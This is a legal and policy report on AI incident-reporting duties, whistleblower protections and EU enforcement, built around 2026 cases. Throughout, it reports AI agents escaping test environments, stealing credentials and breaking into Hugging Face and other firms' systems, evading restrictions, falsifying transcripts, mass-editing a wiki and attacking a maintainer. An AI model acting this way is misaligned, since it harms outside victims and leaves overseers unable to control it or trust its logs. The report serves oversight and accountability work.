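No federal law creates a general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, from September 2026, describes narrower rules. For example, companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

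In October a Federal Trade Commission spokesman said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional" (Geo News, *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*, 2026). A week later, on 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. It encourages them to report control incidents and near-misses voluntarily to NIST and the NSA, after making any reports the law requires.

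The federal definition is much broader than the state ones. Hoefer notes that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. Examples in the guidance include an agent that makes unauthorised financial transactions or contacts outsiders without permission. The definition may gain some legal force indirectly, since National Law Review expects courts, insurers and business partners to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct.

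### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI's agents took credentials and reached internal datasets at Hugging Face, but nobody has reported a death or injury. That rules out the first outcome in Article 3(49). Hugging Face contained the intrusion and repaired the damage, so the event is hard to call an irreversible disruption, even if the company's platform counts as critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is also doubtful, because the permanence of the damage is a factor in the Commission's draft guidance. If the datasets contained personal data, a lawyer could argue that the intrusion infringed the fundamental right to data protection.

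Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition arguably leaves the attack out. The Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. Article 73 fits even less well, because it covers high-risk products such as hiring tools, not an agent in an internal hacking test. The clearest obligation to report the break-in came from the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed voluntarily and which explicitly covers cyberattacks. OpenAI appears to have met the code's five-day limit. It learned of its role on 20 July and went public on 21 July, and Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had informed them before going public.

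GovAI notes that officials in California said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, a kind of conduct the law lists, but nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI lost control of its models, but this caused no death or injury.

The clause on deception comes closest to applying. OpenAI's agents evaded restrictions and falsified parts of some transcripts, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. But the behaviour must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law gives no way to measure this. The developer judges this first and has an obvious interest in deciding that the risk did not increase.

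New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect, but they would probably have given the same result. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' shared definition. But the federal definition fits the break-in well, because OpenAI had told the agents to attack practice targets, but not to leave the test and attack a real company. The guidance containing that definition came out three months later, though, and following it is optional.

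### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

Even a broad reading of "serious incident" might not help the Commission if the Act does not apply to the models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market, but the Act still covers tests in real-world conditions. Some legal experts therefore argue that the Act did not cover the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who agrees that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they start to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

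The official's view makes sense as policy. Lawmakers can exempt a laboratory while its experiments stay inside, but an escape removes the reason for the exemption. The view is weaker as a reading of the text, because the exclusion depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, not on where the model has effects. The Commission could also argue that the escape turned a laboratory test into a real-world one, but nobody planned that test, and no court has ruled on whether an accident can count.

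The break-in involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. The exclusion may not protect OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A strict reading could therefore require OpenAI to report what GPT-5.6 Sol did but not what the more destructive model did. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission has so far only asked for information and has not found a violation.

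The Commission also could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models when the break-in happened. Its powers to do so took effect about three weeks later, on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### When governments may lawfully stay silent

The AI Act's military exclusion, in Article 2(3), depends on a system's purpose and not on who uses it, so it also covers a private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army. If the same system also has a civilian use, the Act applies to that use. Government agencies have no general exemption, so the Act applies to a benefits office that uses a high-risk system, for instance.

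California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion affects two of the four kinds of critical safety incident, catastrophic harm and deception, because their clauses rely on that definition. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control do not mention catastrophic risk, so on their wording they still apply.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency might therefore be able to secure a developer's silence when it buys a model, before any incident happens. Suppose an agency lawfully uses a frontier model to steer drones, the model stops obeying its operators, and a drone kills a bystander. The developer would seem to have a duty to tell California, but it may not if the contract forbids it to disclose anything about the drones.

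The exemption does not cover foreign governments, California's own agencies, or unlawful federal activity. But before reporting unlawful federal activity, a developer would have to decide that its own customer had broken the law. New York and Illinois may have the same exemption if they copied California's definition of catastrophic risk as well as its definition of an incident. The federal guidance imposes no duty to report, so it needs no exemption.

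### A stress test of ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they should. They drew up a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, using AI laws and older rules from finance, public health and other fields. It has eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
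2. Does an existing law exclude this type of use?
3. Did the model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers an immediate response, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should treat them as a group?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity?
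6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The team then applied the procedure to ten documented incidents. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

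| Incident | Outcome | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Triggered an immediate response |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised deepfakes without consent | Escalate | About 6,700 images an hour at the peak, assessed as a group |
| Moltbook, a website for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | A near miss: little harm, but 1.5 million access tokens within reach |
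| Conversations with chatbots caused psychological harm | Escalate | Many small harms, assessed as a group |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | The agent's operator and model remain unknown |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody confirmed that AI played a part |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Existing laws exclude military use |
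| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have given a warning but did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate | Several linked campaigns, assessed as a group |
| A Russian network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Ten chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time |

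Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own, but their second criterion applies those in existing law. The targeting case was therefore discarded before anyone assessed how much harm the systems did. A body that adopted the procedure would discard any military incident in the same way, including one in which an AI system killed many people by mistake.

The procedure also discarded the school shooting, a case in which a developer allegedly stayed silent. Its first criterion is whether AI was a cause, so it misses cases in which a company learned of a danger through its own systems and told nobody.

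The case for escalating the deepfakes and the psychological harm is weaker than it looks. Both passed the severity test after the team grouped many small harms together. But the paper reports that neither reached level 4 in any single category when the team used numerical descriptions of severity. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add those scores up. The sample is also small, and the team acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

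The more useful result for reporting laws is a set of four design patterns that can hide incidents.

SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. But a developer may detect the theft and never learn what the thief did with the weights, so it is badly placed to know whether anyone was hurt. Public health rules avoid this problem for a few diseases. The World Health Organization's regulations, for example, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

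Judging each incident alone can miss the great harm that millions of deepfakes do together, since any one of them may do little. The EU's digital security rules require banks and other financial firms to add up related incidents with the same root cause. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has such a requirement. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) identifies a similar problem in the draft guidelines for Article 73 of the AI Act, which assume that one system causes one event. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination.

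Some reporting thresholds are hard to test in practice, and others are very high. An engineer looking at logs cannot easily tell whether a model has infringed an EU obligation to protect fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, are clear, but a breach affecting 10,000 users could fall below them. The EU's financial rules use lower thresholds that firms can measure, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

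OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm is not a single event with a clear start and end, so a reporting deadline in days makes little sense. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies measure the usual level of such harm and report abnormal changes, much as banks do with fraud losses.

The Hugging Face break-in happened after the team had finished its analysis. It would probably have triggered an immediate response under the third criterion, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

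### Would near-miss reports flood regulators?

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. California already covers internal use, and a developer's report must state whether the incident was associated with it. Covering near misses would matter more there, because the harm threshold excludes most incidents. In the EU, the exclusion for testing is also a problem, so a clear rule on training and evaluation would settle the dispute over Hugging Face for future cases.

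An obvious objection to requiring reports of near misses is that there could be too many to review. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI companies' own monitors already produce so many alerts that checking them is a significant burden. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as harmful events. Hospital figures in the same study imply a much lower ratio, between four and five harmless events for each harmful one, but they include only events that staff reported. The ratio for AI could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

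The little evidence from AI developers suggests that the number of reports would be manageable if the companies did the initial sorting. Anthropic's review after the Hugging Face attack covered more than 140,000 test runs and found three break-ins. If there were 300 near misses for each break-in, the company would have had 900 more events to report. That might overwhelm an emergency office with other duties, but NASA's aviation reporting scheme has received about 40,000 reports a year on average since 1975.

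The total also depends on what counts as one incident. OpenAI's agents made about 13,000 edits to the German wiki in one week. A regulator that required a report on each edit would learn little from most of the reports, whereas a rule like the one for European banks would produce one report on the whole episode.

A lack of candour in incident reports may be a bigger problem than their volume. Hoefer observes that a detailed report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. A developer with good lawyers might respond to a broad duty by filing many short reports that reveal very little. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and frankly. Nobody has yet shown that this works for AI developers.

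The flooding objection is convincing against a duty to report every near miss separately. It is much weaker if developers must always report a short list of events, such as an agent entering an outside computer system without permission, and give only periodic totals for the rest. Such a list would also leave less to the developer's judgement. Google could say that its safety measures had worked when Gemini stopped, but it could not have denied that the model had entered the three companies' systems.

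## Can employees refer an incident safely?

When a developer decides not to report an incident, its staff may be the only other people who have seen the logs. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face stopped its intruder without knowing the source. Any earlier warning would therefore have had to come from someone at OpenAI.

The European Union, California and New York bar employers from sacking, demoting or otherwise punishing some employees who take such a warning to an authority, and Illinois will add its own rules in 2027. These laws do not usually give the employee a right to an investigation, so they mostly protect reports rather than referrals.

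### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. AIWI, which helps AI whistleblowers find lawyers, explains in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees. They need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true and may have shown a violation. AIWI adds that the protection depends on having a contract governed by EU law.

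Each member state puts the directive into its own law. A 2024 Commission report, cited by artificialintelligenceact.eu, found that several states needed to cover a wider range of breaches and strengthen their measures against retaliation.

The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can send a report and documents in any EU language, then answer follow-up questions without giving a name. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* states that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports back within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

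People outside the EU can also use the tool. An employee in California gets the same promise of confidentiality but no European protection against being fired. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, suggests that some US staff could gain protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission through a separate procedure if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders.

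### California

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code (FindLaw), they may report that a developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to look into the problem. Other employees must rely on an older section, 1102.5, which protects reports to any government agency, but only if they concern suspected violations of the law.

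A covered employee can report a danger before it causes a catastrophe, but only if the potential harm reaches the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that a risk of 49 deaths would seem to fall short. A cyberattack of any size does not count either if a person directs it. The institute worries that staff who cannot calculate such a risk will keep quiet.

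It identifies several other gaps:

- The definition of a covered employee could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.
- Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists their removal among the changes made during its passage.
- Outside evaluators have no protection either, whether they make a report or help a government investigation. If Irregular had gone to the attorney general about Gemini, SB 53 would not have stopped Google from dropping the firm.
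- The law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.
- Nothing requires the attorney general to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.
- The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

A lawsuit may deter retaliation better than the fine. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages, but the institute expects that employees could still recover damages. Section 1107.1 provides for legal fees and court orders against retaliation, and preserves any remedies available under other laws.

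It also makes retaliation easier to prove. A covered employee has to show only that reporting contributed to the punishment. The company must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the need for this with a case from January, when OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have little way to tell whether the firing was retaliation.

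### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and subcontractors who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed these protections in March. However, the state's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, still applies and is in some ways stronger than California's. It covers former employees and individual contractors, who may report a suspected violation or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. It is less clear whether the law protects the staff of an evaluation firm, because it refers to the activities of a person's own employer, and the developer is only the firm's client.

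Illinois's SB 315 uses California's definition of a covered employee. Its anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, matches what California already requires of large developers, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as an advance on California. Illinois employees may also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the law amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations.

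No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the developer had broken no law.

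In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the best chance of a vote. Bills that have not passed when a new Congress takes over in January 2027 will lapse. A separate House proposal could also displace some state rules. The office of one of its sponsors says it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The final wording would determine whether the states' whistleblower provisions survived.

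### An engineer sees an escape

Suppose an engineer works on the safety team of a large AI developer. During a test, the company's agents escape the test environment and read files on another firm's server. Nobody is hurt, the other firm doesn't notice, and the developer decides not to report the incident. The engineer thinks someone outside the company should know.

If the engineer works in California, the company's silence is probably lawful because nobody died or was injured, so a protected report to the state would need another ground. The engineer could report a reasonable belief that the agents had deceived the company's monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, since the company would then have had to report the incident itself. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that large developers must also comply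 with their own published safety frameworks. If the company's framework said that testing would stop after an escape, and testing continued, the engineer could report that violation. As a covered employee, the engineer could also warn of a catastrophic danger without alleging any violation, but one harmless escape would be weak evidence of a risk to more than 50 lives.

An engineer in New York would not have to meet that threshold. The law normally requires employees to tell a supervisor first and allow time to fix the problem, but not if they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. It is harder to say whether reading files endangers public health or safety. It plausibly does if the server belongs to a hospital, but perhaps not if it holds a retailer's old invoices. From January, the state's new AI office will also accept reports of critical safety incidents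 from any member of the public. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, according to the amended act on the New York State Senate's website.

The engineer in either state can report to Brussels, but the report would be safest coming from someone employed in the EU. That person would need reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had broken the AI Act. Whether the Act covers models in testing is unsettled, which may help the employee. Someone who relied on the Commission official's view of escapes could argue that the belief was reasonable even if a court later rejected that view.

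The table assumes that the engineer has the reasonable belief that local law requires.

| Action | Employed in California | Employed in New York | Employed in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a manager | Protected | Protected | Protected as an internal report |
| Tell the state attorney general, or a competent national authority in the EU | Protected | Protected, usually after telling a supervisor | Protected |
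| Use the AI Office's tool | Allowed, without EU protection | Allowed, without EU protection | Protected |
| Warn the firm that owns the server | Not clearly protected | Not clearly protected | Not clearly protected |
| Tell a journalist | Not clearly protected | Not clearly protected | Protected only in limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public |

The fourth row is the most troubling because the victim firm may need to replace stolen passwords at once, as Hugging Face did, but the engineer has to report to an authority and hope that it warns the firm. New York's law would let the engineer report directly to the victim if it were a US public body, such as the Philadelphia police.

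### Secrecy agreements and trade secrets

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

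California now forbids frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees making protected reports. But Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and the ban does not clearly cover an agreement that only restricts public criticism. Article 21 of the EU directive goes further. It protects people who report in line with the directive from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

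Developers legitimately worry that reports will reveal trade secrets or unfixed security holes. Article 21 also protects reports containing trade secrets if the person meets the directive's conditions. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act does not mention foreign officials, so an engineer in San Francisco who sends the same file to officials in Sacramento and Brussels may have immunity only for the disclosure to Sacramento. The Act also does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. The engineer can reduce the risk by giving dates, the systems involved and the location of the logs, and leaving out code and details of the attack.

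### Mistaken and partial reports

An employee may have seen only part of an incident, or misread it. Even the logs can be wrong, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts. An authority should therefore check a report before acting on it, but it shouldn't demand proof from the employee, who cannot order the company to hand over the rest of the records. The laws deal with dishonesty separately. Article 23 of the directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, and a New York court can make an employee pay the employer's legal costs for a baseless retaliation suit.

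California gives less protection to employees who are unsure. A covered employee needs only good faith to use a large developer's anonymous internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore have no protection if the company identifies them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. This may be easy if only five people have seen the logs.

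### Use of the channels since 2025

Little is known about how often employees use these channels. The Commission's page on its tool gives no figures. California's attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. There are no public cases, but the channels are confidential, so employees may have used them.

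None of the 2026 incidents described earlier is publicly known to have come to light because an employee referred it to investigators. People familiar with OpenAI's handling of the German wiki spoke to Reuters instead. If they were employees in California, SB 53 does not clearly protect them for doing so.

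## Who can start an investigation in the European Union?

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission uses that power through the AI Office. An employee can warn the AI Office, and members of the public, companies, national authorities and a panel of scientists can ask for action in certain cases, but no one can make the office investigate. If the scientists send a formal alert, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers.

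In 2026, the Commission sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies told it about their agents' break-ins. No complaint or alert seems to have prompted its first steps. By 4 December it was reportedly planning formal proceedings against both companies but had opened none.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act | The authority must take the complaint into account |
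| Complaint under Article 89(2) | A company whose AI system integrates a model | Facts and reasons that point to an infringement | The Commission examines the complaint but need not investigate |
| Qualified alert under Article 90 | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the "systemic risk" class | The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers |
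| Request under Article 88(2) | A national market surveillance authority | That it needs the Commission's help with its own tasks, and that the request is proportionate | The Commission considers the request but need not agree |
| Own initiative | The Commission | No outside request needed | The Commission decides |

### Complaints from the public

Any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority under Article 85 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*). Complainants need not have suffered harm or live in the EU. They have standing because the authority must take their complaints into account in its work, but it can consider a complaint and then do nothing more.

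The AI Office is the relevant authority for some AI systems. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* says these are mainly systems that a company has built on its own model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged infringement in detail. The AI Office tells complainants if their complaint falls outside its remit and, if they agree, can pass it to a national authority.

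The tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model developers. Article 55 includes the duty to report serious incidents, so the public cannot use the tool to complain that a developer failed to report one.

People may be able to make that complaint indirectly. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, points out that Article 85 itself does not exclude infringements by model developers. On one reading, the "relevant" authority is the one in the complainant's country. That authority would have to take the complaint into account and could ask the Commission to use its powers under Article 88(2).

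Nobody has confirmed this reading in practice. It would exclude victims based outside the EU, who have no home authority there. The national authority would also have to show that it needed the Commission's help to carry out its own tasks, which mostly concern AI systems rather than the models they are built on.

### Complaints from companies that build on models

Article 89(2) allows complaints about model developers, but only from "downstream providers". These are companies whose AI systems integrate a model, such as a firm that sells a legal research assistant built on a GPT model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) tells these companies to email a signed form explaining why they qualify and giving enough information to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission promises to examine each complaint, treat it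 confidentially and say if it is ineligible.

A well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry, according to Mondaq. Downstream providers receive technical information from the developer and know how its model behaves in their products. But they don't see the developer's internal tests, where most of the 2026 incidents began.

Complaining may also hurt a small firm's business, because the firm would be putting its name to an accusation against a supplier it depends on. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after it closes a file, and that the accused company can read the file to defend itself.

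### Could Hugging Face have complained?

Hugging Face had no clear formal route. It might count as a downstream provider if it offers an AI system that integrates a model, which is plausible for an AI company. A hospital or police force that suffered the same break-in usually would not qualify. The Commission's guidance is also unclear on whether a downstream provider can complain about a developer whose models it does not use.

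The downstream channel covers only developers' duties for models they have placed on the EU market. Hugging Face could therefore try to complain about GPT-5.6 Sol, but would find it harder to complain about the unreleased research model.

Hugging Face could instead use Article 85 and describe the agents as an AI system that OpenAI had built on its own models. That might bring them within the AI Office's remit, but Hugging Face would then have to say which of the rules on AI systems the agents had broken. Most of those rules apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents usually count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. They also note that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

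The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to the developer, not for its victims, who can only write an ordinary letter to the Commission. A Commission official said the AI Office would monitor concerns raised by national regulators and EU citizens, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A letter from a well-known victim might well persuade the Commission to act, but it would not give the victim a right to a decision.

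### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, whose developers have extra duties.

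Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert needs the support of a simple majority, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must give the relevant facts, the reasons for it and a point of contact at the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers. A separate regulation on how the panel works sets the two-week deadline for deciding whether to act, the only such deadline on any of the four outside routes.

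The panel cannot compel a developer to hand over documents or give it access to a model. If at least a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. It must show that the information is necessary and the request proportionate, and the AI Office can refuse. The panel would therefore depend on the Commission for a developer's records even if the Commission did not want to pursue that developer.

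This matters less if the evidence is public, because an alert may include information the panel has gathered itself, and the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk. The posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki could have supported an alert without the company's help. If an escape was recorded only in a developer's logs, someone would have to tell the panel about it before the panel could issue an alert.

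The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. The Commission's accounts of the panel's October and November meetings mention none, though one could have been confidential. The panel had little reason to send an alert about OpenAI or Anthropic, since the Commission was already asking them questions. An alert would be more useful for an incident that the Commission was ignoring.

In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised rules that reserve at least one seat for each member state and 80% of seats for experts from the EU and its close neighbours. Zenner feared they would produce a panel of generalists with little knowledge of the most advanced models. But the Commission later appointed specialists in testing models, cyberattacks and developers' security, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern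 AI.

### The Commission's own initiative

The Commission can also act without a complaint or an alert, as A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI 14 enforcement of the AI Act* explains. This route is the broadest, but it works only if the Commission hears of an incident and has the staff to pursue it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* shows how few people worked on AI safety at the office before it gained its full powers.

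The Commission has also promised "increased trust" to developers who sign the Code of Practice. It says it will focus on whether they follow the code, so artificialintelligenceact.eu suggested that complaints and alerts from others might be important. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced scrutiny despite signing.

If the Commission decides not to act, no national authority can take over, because only the Commission can enforce the rules on models. A complainant could ask the European Ombudsman to look at how the Commission handled a complaint, but the Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to investigate a developer.

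### From questions to fines

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that developers must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to check whether they have complied. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers. A request could cover logs and internal messages. But the power applies to developers, so it does not directly cover a contractor such as Irregular, which was Anthropic's partner in the tests where Claude entered three organisations' systems.

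If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the scientific panel. The Commission can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks. The developer must provide access. If the Act covers a model that never reached the market, an evaluation might let investigators rerun the research model that OpenAI locked away in July.

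Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk in the EU if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. These measures could cost a developer more than a fine. Help Net Security quotes Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data protection company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

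Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties under the Act, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model or does not carry out a required measure. The Commission could therefore fine a developer for obstructing an inquiry even if the developer's original conduct was lawful.

The Commission can inspect a company's premises and interview people there for AI systems under its exclusive supervision, according to Mondaq. In a case about a model, it may instead have to rely on what the developer sends and on its own tests.

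### What the Commission did in 2026

The Commission first heard about the break-ins from the companies, which briefed it before going public. On 31 July officials said they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally, Reuters reported. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, criticised Europe's reaction to the Hugging Face attack as "silence". But the Commission's enforcement powers over model developers did not take effect until 2 August.

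It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Several accounts date them to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies had already received them. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The 29 August date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy.

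More than 30 companies received requests. Virkkunen later said about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 other companies got questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. They came after the summer's break-ins but concerned companies' general practices rather than one incident.

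The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking that a reply is optional. A company may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, although it can face a fine if it answers and misleads the office. But a company can face a fine for ignoring a request about a model, according to Mondaq. Virkkunen also described the requests as binding, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

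In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely only on what developers told it. By then the Commission had learned of further activity, including claims that OpenAI's agents had used RubyGems, a site for sharing software, to communicate before the Hugging Face break-in.

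On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss models escaping their developers' control. In an interview published that day, she named OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time as recipients of requests and said several Chinese companies had received them too. The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the incidents. The panel contributed some of these questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

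The companies had to describe every incident in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether the incident had affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The request therefore also covered incidents that the public did not know about. A company that left one out could be fined for an incomplete answer, but the Commission would first have to learn of the omission from someone else.

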